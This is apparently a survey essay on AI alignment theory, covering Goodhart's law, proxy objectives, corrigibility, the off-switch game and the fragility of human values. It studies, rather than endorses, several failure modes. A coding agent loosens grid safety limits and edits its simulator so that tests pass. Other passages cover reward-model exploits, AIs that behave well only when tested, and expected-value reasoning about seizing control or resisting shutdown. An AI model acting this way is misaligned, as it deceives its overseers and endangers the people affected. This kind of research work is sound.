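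Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The system first uses spare capacity to raise revenue and engagement, and the total rises to about 19.5. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being until both reach zero, and the total falls to about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every possible pair of attributes in the proxy eventually led to a loss.

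The theorem does not specify timing. In this example, people are better off for a while, and a designer who stopped the system at the right moment would be pleased with it.

### Two goods and one budget

The harm from omitting a good from the proxy depends on how people value it in combination with other goods. Suppose two goods, *a* and *b*, share a budget of 100. Both start at 25, and the proxy counts only *a*. The AI first spends the unused 50 on *a*, then converts *b* into more *a*. The table shows how true value changes under three assumptions about how the values of the two goods combine.

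| Stage | *a* | *b* | Sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Spare budget used | 75 | 25 | 100 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| Little *b* left | 99 | 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| Almost no *b* left | almost 100 | 0.000001 | 100 | 10.0 | −9.2 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | falls without limit |

The plain sum suits two brands of tea when people don't mind which they drink. In that case, leaving one brand out of the objective does no harm. The example fails the compactness condition because a gain in one brand can make up for any loss of the other.

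With square roots, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, but plenty of one good can still make up for having none of the other. The AI undoes all its gains and leaves people exactly as well off as they were at the start. The website example also involves square roots, because the cost of each attribute is its square.

With logarithms, each halving of *b* subtracts 0.69 points, while all the growth in *a* from 75 to 100 adds only 0.29. If *a* is consumer goods and *b* is breathable air, the logarithmic column is much closer to the truth than the other two.

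The outcome also depends on how low *b* can fall. If a law kept *b* from falling below 10, the AI would stop at 90 and 10. The sum of logarithms would then be 6.8, which is still better than at the start. Guaranteeing a minimum of a good that the objective omits can thus prevent a catastrophe, but someone has to know which good is missing.

### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that three changes to the set-up let people gain from the robot. Their proofs assume compactness, some smoothness conditions and diminishing returns.

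One remedy is to keep the AI from affecting anything the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy matches true utility when the other attributes don't change. In the two-goods example, the AI would raise *a* to 75 and leave *b* at 25. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged, it is hard to make an AI avoid side effects on a large and unknown set of attributes.

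Another is to let the person look at the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This is useless against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a vast amount of *b* for a tiny gain in *a* before anyone looks. The best result the person could guarantee would be no gain at all, by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assumed an *efficient* robot, which gives up attributes missing from the proxy only to the extent that this helps the ones in it.

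With such a robot, the person should choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, where a little more of the budget would add most to her utility. In the square-root case, when *a* is 75 and *b* is 25, another unit of *b* adds about 0.1 and another unit of *a* about 0.06, so she should tell the robot to maximise *b* instead. Utility then rises to its maximum of 14.1 when both goods reach 50. If the robot shifts one unit a day and she checks every week, it will overshoot by at most about seven units, which lowers utility by less than 0.04. If it can shift the remaining 50 units of *a* between two checks, utility falls back to 10.

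The proof requires that the robot not change the world too quickly compared with how often people can react, a condition that echoes Wiener's warning about fast machines. The robot must also leave people able to change its objective, so the remedy assumes corrigibility rather than providing a way to achieve it. And the person has to know what she cares about most in the current state of the world. This is easier than listing everything in advance, but people may still overlook a slow decline in something like community well-being.

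Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person tells the robot to trade off the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and keep all the others fixed. Repeating this leads to the best world the resources allow. This combination also requires engineers to meet the conditions of both remedies.

### Objectives that count everything, but with errors

An objective can include everything people value and still measure it badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled this as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. They found that the outcome of pursuing *M* depends on how often extreme errors occur.

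An employer might hire the person with the highest test score out of a million applicants. If the errors in the scores follow a bell curve, huge errors are almost impossible, and the top scorer is probably both able and lucky. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, the top score may come from a typing mistake that added ten thousand points, in which case it is almost no evidence of ability.

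El-Mhamdi and Hoang found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors in the measure follow a bell curve. But if the errors follow a power law (one kind of heavy tail) with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier.

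These results are simplest when the error is independent of the goal, but that assumption is often unrealistic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops it. When both the goal and the error have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. When the goal has a light tail and the error a heavy one, the paper gives an example in which too much optimisation does harm.

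A small flaw can matter even without frequent extreme errors, for example when an objective gives a little credit for a mere means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a final goal worth a large amount *M*. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in the ordinary state. Suppose *M* is 1,000 and the wait is 10,000 steps. Going for the final goal then earns about 0.1 per step on average. If the flawed objective credits the stepping stone with a twentieth of *M*, staying there appears to earn 50 per step, so the agent stays there forever and its true reward is −1 per step. A person who keeps putting off retirement to earn more money for it makes a similar mistake.

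### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated how much information it would take to write an objective good enough to avoid all this.

In their model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe. The designer's true preferences give each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy objective before the agent has learned how the world works. The agent then learns everything relevant about the world and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score.

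The model covers only objectives that score outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call these objectives *consequentialist*. The model doesn't cover an AI trained to imitate people's actions, for example. But consequentialist objectives are hard to do without, because they let a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer reward an AI for curing it.

#### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average result from an agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average result from a highly capable agent whose objective is unrelated to the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot of this kind might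 rearrange the world to match a random pattern.

The primordial value is assumed to be close to zero and the contemporary value much higher. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the two, so an AI that causes one does considerably worse than an AI that does nothing useful.

This definition doesn't mention deaths or extinction. It also averages over many possible worlds and preferences, so a designer who falls below the threshold on average could still get a good outcome in a particular case. The large gap between the two baselines is an assumption, and someone who thinks that pursuing a random goal with great skill would usually leave people alone will not accept it.

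In their example of a catastrophe, an electricity company gives a coding agent an objective based on the number of power cuts and on regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent loosens the safety limits to reduce the number of cuts, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a huge blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once it noticed them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

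#### The lower bound

The main theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the designer's true preferences that the proxy must carry if the result is to stay above the threshold on average:

bits ≥ (1 / attainability) × *D*(threshold, baseline)

*Attainability* is the chance that an agent that knows the world, and tries to bring about one particular outcome, will succeed. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest. The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results around it. *D* is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

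*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, *D* is about 2.33 bits. The proxy must then carry at least 23 bits if attainability is one in ten, and at least about 2.3 million bits if it is one in a million.

Even 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many phone photos. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. Marklund and colleagues support that claim with estimates about real outcomes. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

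Attainability affects the answer far more than the baseline does. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million raises *D* only from 2.3 to about 9. For *D* to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. This is conceivable if outcomes are arbitrary strings of data, since nearly all such strings are noise. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a possible outcome.

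#### Why the bound holds

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simple case. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe and either attainable or not, all independently. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and one in ten is attainable.

1. Paint each outcome at random in one of ten colours, then draw a colour. Only outcomes of that colour are attainable, so each outcome still has a one-in-ten chance.
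2. The designer has to write the objective before the draw. Afterwards, the agent brings about whichever outcome of the drawn colour has the highest score.
3. If the objective contained no information about what is safe, the top outcome of each colour would be safe one time in a hundred. Raising this to one time in two takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes of that colour.
4. Knowing which red outcomes are safe reveals nothing about the blue ones. The designer therefore has to provide the information for each colour separately, which makes 23.3 bits for all ten.
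5. Concentrating on a few colours doesn't save anything, because each further increase in safety for the same colour costs more than the last.

If attainability is one in a million, there are a million colours. The designer is in effect making contingency plans for a world whose possibilities only the agent will know. A less capable agent would be less dangerous here, because it could not reliably find and bring about the outcome with the highest score.

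### Goldilocks' Law

If nobody can write a safe objective for an extremely capable agent, designers could limit the agent's capability instead. Marklund and colleagues proved that the right limit can make even a poor objective useful, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". An agent with no ability to pursue the objective yields only the contemporary value, while an agent with too much ability causes a catastrophe under the conditions of the earlier theorem. An agent with an intermediate level of ability can do better than either.

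Their limited agent balances scoring well on the proxy against staying close to a harmless way of behaving. A number λ (lambda) sets the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows, it gives the proxy more weight.

The proof concerns what happens when λ rises slightly above zero. A proxy made up of a faint trace of the true preferences and a lot of random noise still scores better options higher on average. The agent therefore starts to favour the better of its harmless options, and the average result improves. The rate of improvement depends on how strong the trace is and how much the options differ in true value, and it is zero if they are all equally good.

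This proves that some suitable proxy and some useful level of pressure exist, however little information the designer can provide. It doesn't show where that level is, how large the gain will be, or whether a particular proxy will work. In the two-goods example with square roots, stopping when *a* reaches 75 gives 13.7 and continuing to the end gives 10, but an AI that sees only *a* can't tell when to stop.

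Developers already use limits of this kind when they stop training early or penalise a system for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two patterns of behaviour are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that this penalty can fail if the errors in the objective are heavy-tailed. The system can then stay extremely close to its earlier version and achieve an enormous proxy score while being no more useful than before.

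A new version can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the earlier version by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally exploiting a huge scoring error. Suppose the earlier version has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an answer whose score is a million points too high. A new version that produces such an answer once in 10,000 times raises its average score by 100, but its KL divergence from the earlier version is less than 0.002. If the errors followed a bell curve, errors this large would be so rare that the penalty would be prohibitive.

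Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", meaning that the benefit disappears, which is much milder than a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense. They also proved that relaxing the penalty makes the system more and more useful if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. They found that the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, but doubted that errors are independent in practice. They suggested capping the reward as a fix, so that no single error can add very much to it.

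Their result means that limiting how far behaviour may change does not always limit what the system can exploit. This is consistent with Goldilocks' Law, which concerns a finite number of options and a proxy that the designer is free to choose. Marklund and colleagues point out that limits restrict the good an AI can do as well as the harm, and they call for ways to reduce the risk without sacrificing capability.

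### How far the assumptions hold

#### Independent rewards

The bound of 2.3 million bits depends on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. This is plainly false of human preferences, since anyone who learns that people dislike a blackout on Monday can guess that they would dislike one on Tuesday.

Marklund and colleagues extended their theorem to allow for some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into groups. All the outcomes in a group are equally good, and the groups are independent of each other. The same formula holds, except that attainability now means the chance of reaching any outcome in a given group.

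They argue this need not help much. If similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, reaching any outcome in a group is no easier than reaching a particular one, so the bound stays the same. For example, if no drug can cure a certain disease, every outcome in which a drug cures it is impossible.

But the bound is far lower if the members of a group are attainable independently. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Four bits would not be enough to make a real AI safe, but the theorem then gives no reason to think that safety requires an impractical amount of information.

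The truth is probably somewhere in between. "The electricity stays on and nobody gets hurt" covers countless outcomes, and a capable agent could surely bring about at least one of them. But outcomes that look alike may differ in some detail that people care about, and in that case the groups of outcomes have to be much smaller. How small they have to be depends on whether human values are fragile.

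The extension also keeps the assumption that nothing carries over from one group to another, although a short rule such as "more deaths are worse" applies to many groups. Marklund and colleagues describe their version of generalisation as an extreme case and leave a fuller treatment to later work. Their extension shows that generalisation doesn't automatically remove the problem, but the problem might not persist under the kinds of generalisation that people and neural networks achieve.

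#### A fixed objective

In the coloured-outcomes example, the designer needs so much information because she has to prepare for every colour. If she could wait until after the draw, she would need to provide information only about the colour that came up. By the same reasoning, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.33.

Learning people's preferences while the AI is in use would have roughly this effect. Marklund and colleagues mention that the designer can comment on what the agent does, and that the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or look for signs of people's wishes in its surroundings. They do not prove that such learning prevents catastrophe, and they list this as a question for future research. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on regular check-ins is a partial answer, for robots that are slow, efficient and correctable.

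In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued that there is very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly for AI in the real world. He therefore proposed that machines be uncertain about the true objective and able to learn about it, which he expected to make them more controllable and deferential. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote that such a machine would still have to pursue people's objectives while unsure what they are.

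A machine that is uncertain about what people want can gain by asking before it acts. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that people would value an action at 10 and a 20% chance that they would value it at −100. The expected value is −12 if it acts at once, 0 if it does nothing, and 8 if it asks first and acts only with approval. A machine that was certain about the objective would gain nothing by asking.

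The calculation assumes that the machine recognises that people might object to the action, and that it describes the action honestly. It also assumes that people understand the description well enough to give the right answer and have time to give it. A machine that is wrongly confident about what people want will not ask, even if its design allows it to.

#### A full maximiser

Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its world perfectly and always picks the option with the highest expected score. No real system does this. Developers train many current systems for a limited period, then freeze their weights and release them. Marklund and colleagues point out that such a system is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they consider it important to find out when that happens.

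A system also doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to cause trouble. The widget-making AI with a target of 15 still had a reason to seek control. Kwa and colleagues also examined an agent that picks at random among all the options that score above some cut-off. If errors are heavy-tailed, the agent's choices eventually become no better than average as the cut-off rises, because most options that pass do so only through errors in their scores. The agent wastes its effort but does no damage, because errors in this model don't use up resources that people need. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, raising the score does use up such resources, so an AI may do good if it stops early but great harm if it continues.

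## Whether a nearly right goal is good enough

Developers can't expect to give an AI exactly the goal they intend. How dangerous this is depends on what happens when the goal is nearly right. Neither the comparison with momentum nor the information bound is enough to determine that.

### The case for a small target

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. In his best-known example, a mind has nearly all human values but never gets bored. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy, but not whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody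 would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would. The post mostly states this conclusion and relies on his earlier writing to defend it.

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares a goal that is 90% right to a telephone number with nine of its ten digits correct. Dialling that number doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the right person. MIRI concluded that making a goal safe is more like meeting a threshold than improving safety by ten per cent at a time.

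MIRI's current statement, *The Problem* (2024), distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. In its view, developers are so far from being able to give an AI a goal that they could not even cause a Midas-type catastrophe, in which the AI faithfully pursues a badly chosen one. Training instead produces unpredictable stand-ins for the goal, as natural selection did in people. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets because most of them would be very bad for people.

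Yudkowsky's emphasis has changed in the same way. In a 2025 essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him as explaining that his book with Soares "does not go very hard" on the fragility of value. Yudkowsky thought current methods were too poor to produce an AI that cares about love, happiness and honour but not about music and freedom. He expected goals that look roughly right in training but that, outside it, are best satisfied by something far from what anyone hoped.

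### Three separate claims

These arguments draw on three claims that people often run together:

- *Complexity*: human values have many parts, so a full description of them would be long.
- *Fragility*: a goal that lacks one of these parts can lead to a nearly worthless future.
- *Inaccuracy*: training cannot produce a goal close enough to avoid this.

None of them implies the others. A stew with twenty ingredients is complex but not fragile, since it tastes fine without the bay leaf. A four-digit PIN is fragile despite being simple, because three correct digits won't unlock the phone. Telephone numbers are also fragile, yet phones routinely dial them correctly, so a small target can be easy to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a similar point about aircraft: very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but flight is common because designers aimed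 for it.

The lottery comparison therefore supports pessimism only to the extent that training resembles a random draw. MIRI expects training to miss the intended goal mainly because of the analogy with natural selection and because developers cannot check which goal a network has learned. Both are reasons to doubt that training will be accurate, but neither shows how large the error will be.

### Grace's objections

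Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubted both that human values are fragile and that an AI would learn them inaccurately. She pointed out that people's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. One person might also reach different conclusions depending on chance events during that reflection. If an AI's values fell within this range, she argued, the result should be no worse on average than a future determined by other people. Incentives widen the acceptable range further, since even quite nasty people mostly behave well when it benefits them, though this probably works less well on more capable systems. Anyone arguing that AI poses this risk therefore has to show that nobody can align an AI closely enough, not just that nobody can do it perfectly, and Grace noted that nobody knows how close an AI's values need to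 be.

Carlsmith points out that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility would also apply to small differences between two people's values. Anyone who accepts these arguments should therefore worry about a future optimised for a neighbour's values, and if that worry seems far-fetched, that is a reason to doubt the arguments. Their defenders can answer that an AI is likely to differ from people much more than people differ from each other.

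Grace also objected that Yudkowsky's examples leave out a component of human values entirely, such as boredom, which tells us little about smaller errors. A drawing of a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators almost never forget the nose. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child might forget the nose when drawing a face. A system that learns from a vast number of examples makes other mistakes, and Grace thought that an AI which learned her values as well as AI had learned faces might carry them out better than she does.

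In the two-goods model from the mathematical results, leaving out a good is far worse than misjudging its importance. In the version with logarithms, the best split of the budget of 100 between *a* and *b* is 50 and 50, which gives a true value of 7.82. An AI that also uses logarithms but wrongly puts 60% of the weight on *a* chooses 60 and 40, which gives 7.78. With 90% of the weight on *a*, the true value is still 6.80. It falls without limit only as the weight on *b* goes to zero, which amounts to leaving *b* out.

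Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how large an error in an AI's goals would have to be to cause a catastrophe. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He describes two kinds of error that would be large enough. A system might count human disempowerment as much less bad than it is, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh disempowerment. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some errors, but he finds that those in the usual examples, such as a simple game-playing agent that collected keys instead of opening chests, are far smaller than this.

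### When accuracy on ordinary cases is not enough

Those who think human value is fragile can reply that Grace's face generator has an easier job than a maximiser, because it produces typical faces like those it learned from, whereas a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in its training.

The two-goods model can illustrate this too. Suppose an AI learns the value of the goods only from cases where each is between 45 and 55. Within that range, a logarithm is almost a straight line, so the AI might learn this formula:

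learned score = 7.82 + 1.02 × (*a* − 50)/50 + 0.98 × (*b* − 50)/50

The formula is within 0.2% of the truth on every case in that range, so an inspector who tested it there would be satisfied. But if the AI searches every possible split of the budget for the highest learned score, it puts everything into *a* and nothing into *b*. That split has a learned score of 7.86, slightly above the 7.82 for an even split, while true value falls without limit.

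The formula includes both goods and weights them correctly to within 2%, but it doesn't capture how much more the last remaining units of a good matter than the others. No case in the training range could have revealed this. Two goals may therefore look similar on every test developers run and still lead to very different futures. The example doesn't show that real networks make this mistake, and a network trained on a few cases of scarcity probably wouldn't.

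Carlsmith shows when such errors matter by contrasting two tasks, recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs and constructing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers do the first well enough to be useful, even though slight alterations that would not fool a person can fool them. The second is more demanding, because the search goes straight to whatever image the network scores as most cat-like. Grace's optimism is most plausible for an AI that chooses among fairly ordinary options, and much less so for one that searches far beyond them.

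Grace herself acknowledged that training might accidentally produce an exception, a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goal its developers want. Its real goal could then be almost anything, and its good performance on training cases would be no evidence that this goal is close to the intended one.

### Whether a superhuman AI would know what people meant

A system clever enough to overpower humanity would surely understand that people who ask for happiness don't want to spend their lives on a drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, developed this thought into an argument that many doomsday scenarios are incoherent. In his title example, an AI has the goal of maximising human happiness and forces everyone onto a supply of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. His argument runs roughly as follows:

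1. A superintelligent AI would know that its own reasoning is fallible. Its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities may be wrong, it has to cut its searches short, and its engineers may have made mistakes.
2. The programmers tell it that the drip is not what they intended, which is strong evidence that something has gone wrong.
3. To continue anyway, the AI would have to treat its conclusion as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
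4. That doctrine contradicts what the AI knows about itself. An intelligent system could not tolerate the contradiction, and would redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

This works against an AI that has concluded that the drip is what the programmers meant, since their protest shows that it isn't. But an AI with the goal of maximising some measure of happiness need not have drawn any conclusion about what they meant. It could agree that they wrote the wrong goal and still pursue it. Knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to check that the drip works, but no reason to adopt a different goal. Similarly, people don't stop liking sweets when they learn that the taste for sugar evolved because it led to nutritious food. MIRI makes the general point that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

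Loosemore is more persuasive about safeguards. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without checking first. The AI cannot skip checking for efficiency if checking is a condition on every action rather than one more quantity to maximise.

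He also argued that the scenarios assume a rigid, logic-based machine with an explicitly stated goal. He contrasted this with systems in which many simple elements jointly settle on an answer that satisfies many weak constraints. Today's neural networks are closer to the second kind, so this part of his argument has held up well. But his working examples were the seven billion people then alive, and some people understand what others want and disregard it.

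### What language models' understanding settles

Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, already far from the best model available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours, it refused and said its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad concludes that we shouldn't assume future systems will need to be given their goals as crude formulas.

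Carlsmith adds that such understanding might influence motivation because language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in their development, and later training can build on these concepts. Natural selection could not build on a concept of genetic fitness in this way, because until recently no human had one.

This evidence shows that an AI can grasp intentions nobody has spelled out, long before it is capable of overpowering anyone. The complexity of human values is therefore much less of an obstacle than it seemed when people expected to write the goal by hand.

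GPT-4o's answer doesn't settle whether that understanding controls what the system does. GPT-4o only described what it would do, and a model trained to give answers that people approve of would probably give this one regardless of what governed its behaviour elsewhere. Thorstad also asked it about the terrible plan directly. A system that searches for plans on its own would have to reject terrible ones that nobody has thought to ask about. To find out whether it does, researchers have to watch how systems act when getting a high score conflicts with the intended goal.

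### Goals that are limited or easily satisfied

If giving an AI exactly the right goal is too difficult, developers might choose a kind of goal for which near misses are harmless, such as one with a short horizon. As Grace pointed out, a chess player who mainly wants to win the current timed game has no use for a plan to get rich and pay for better training. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century, so she saw limited commercial demand for AI with very distant goals. Carlsmith similarly thinks companies will want AI that works towards results over years, but not over the whole future of the universe. AI with short horizons could still do useful work, such as monitoring other systems. A modest target such as the 15 widgets would also need a deadline or a penalty for using resources.

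Yudkowsky and Soares object that such limits are unlikely to survive in a system with a complicated mix of preferences. If even one preference is open-ended, so is the whole mix, and the AI can always use a little more matter and energy. If an AI has twenty independent drives, each with a 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 88%.

Carlsmith answers that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that AI will have many unrelated drives. He also argues that an open-ended drive gives an AI a reason to take over, but not necessarily a decisive one. Suppose an AI would gain 1 point from a successful takeover and lose 10 from a failed one. With even odds, the expected result is −4.5, so the AI does better by leaving people in charge. If success were certain and the takeover had no downside, the expected result would be 1, and even this weak drive would be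 enough. This argument is therefore strongest for AI of intermediate capability, for which a takeover would be difficult and risky, and weakest for the superhuman systems that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

Limits also make an AI less useful. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal persistently despite obstacles. If so, the demand for AI that can manage long projects will push developers away from the safest designs.

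### An AI that is unsure of its objective

Russell's proposal of a machine that is uncertain what people want would also leave more room for error in specifying its goal. He, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues studied the idea in a model called the off-switch game. In the game, a machine with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to press the off switch.

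Suppose the machine estimates a 90% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 9, because she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Her knowledge makes waiting worth 2 more than acting at once, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working. This improves on the attempt Soares described, in which the system was indifferent to its button and might delete the code for it.

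But real people make mistakes, and the machine may become more confident as it learns. The table compares the machine above with one that has become 99% sure the plan is good.

| | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 7 | 9.7 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 9 | 9.9 |
| Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Error rate above which waiting no longer pays | 18% | 2% |

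The more confident the machine is, the less human error it tolerates. If it is 99% confident, it would do better, by its own estimate, to ignore a person who is wrong one time in ten. Ignoring that person is harmless, and might even be desirable, if the machine's confidence is justified.

The most serious objection is that the machine may be confident without justification. It can learn the right objective only if that objective is among the possibilities it considers. If all of them treat a faster cure for cancer as an improvement and none gives weight to consent, more evidence will make the machine more certain of a wrong objective, and it will interpret a person's attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Designers no longer have to specify the objective itself, but they still have to specify a range of possible objectives and a rule for inferring the right one from what people do. Specifying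 a suitable range should be easier than specifying the exact objective, but the game doesn't show that designers will succeed.

### Rejecting a takeover without sharing all human values

Corrigibility can also be a lasting part of an AI's motivation that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Carlsmith, who wrote his essay in a personal capacity shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks aiming for this leaves much more room for error than aiming for human values as a whole.

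Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's distinction between two kinds of AI. A "sovereign" AI has values so good that people could safely let it run the future without correcting it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but accepts correction and doesn't seize control. For the sovereign kind, he accepts that value is fragile, meaning that if an AI's long-term goals are slightly wrong and it optimises for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he points out that even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over, because it could then bring about the good future more reliably. Sharing human values and rejecting a takeover are therefore different properties, and he thinks developers should aim for AI that rejects a takeover.

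The motivations he has in mind apply to actions, not long-term outcomes. An honest person doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and might refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing will lead her to tell five later. Similarly, a corrigible AI would obey an instruction to shut down, even though it could then follow no further instructions. An AI with such motivations rejects dishonest or disobedient actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, so it never searches for the most honest or obedient action imaginable.

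Carlsmith thinks filters of this kind still work well when they are slightly wrong. Suppose Bob and Sally are both committed to honesty but would disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases. If Sally can be trusted in an unusual situation, the small difference between their concepts of honesty gives little reason to expect Bob to cheat. An AI might likewise have learned a slightly strange concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that still rules out the same dangerous actions. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong standards of conduct lead to attempts at takeover. Any such argument would also have to be consistent with how often current systems behave well in situations unlike their training. He complains that people who treat bad behavior in those situations as evidence should also count the good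 behavior.

He also sets out several difficulties:

- An AI that won't lie might find a way to take over without lying. The more routes to power it has, the less it helps to block some of them.
- A restriction with too little weight gives way when the stakes are high. One with absolute weight might stop the AI from doing anything that carries a tiny risk of breaking it.
- An AI might come to understand the world in new terms, so that its old concept of lying no longer applies as it used to.

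The strongest objection is that people will want the same AI to pursue ambitious goals. If they tell it to earn as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law, the law becomes an obstacle to earning more. The AI is useful because it can find clever ways around obstacles, and the same ability helps it find gaps in the restriction. The comparison with recognising cats is weakest here, because photographs don't change in response to a classifier's gaps, while a capable planner might come up with exactly the actions that its concept of lawbreaking fails to cover.

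Carlsmith proposes relying on more than the AI's motivation. Developers can limit its opportunities to seize power, which leaves fewer gaps for its restrictions to cover, and can make it more capable only in settings without such opportunities. They can then test it extensively before using it for anything important. MIRI doubts that such tests would reveal much. Watching a candidate for high office play a board game, when he knows he is being watched, doesn't show whether he would abuse power, and testing an AI that has no real chance to take over is similar. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously, especially if an AI might deliberately behave well in tests. He thinks that relying on superhuman AI with strange motivations to reject power might work but would be "extremely dangerous". He would rather use less capable systems, which are easier to restrain and check, to help find a method that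 doesn't require this reliance.

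## Theory of what happens to goals under self-modification

Even if developers give an AI a goal close enough to the intended one, or a willingness to accept correction, they still need the AI to keep that goal or willingness as it modifies itself. Theorists have worked out when an ideally rational system would change its own goals, and how much of that answer still holds for systems that make mistakes.

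### The argument for goal preservation

An AI that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by its present goal, the only standard it has at that moment. Suppose Bostrom's paperclip maker expects to make a billion paperclips and discovers a way to turn itself into a staple maker. The new version would be satisfied with its staples, but it would make no paperclips. The AI rejects the change because it scores zero by its present goal.

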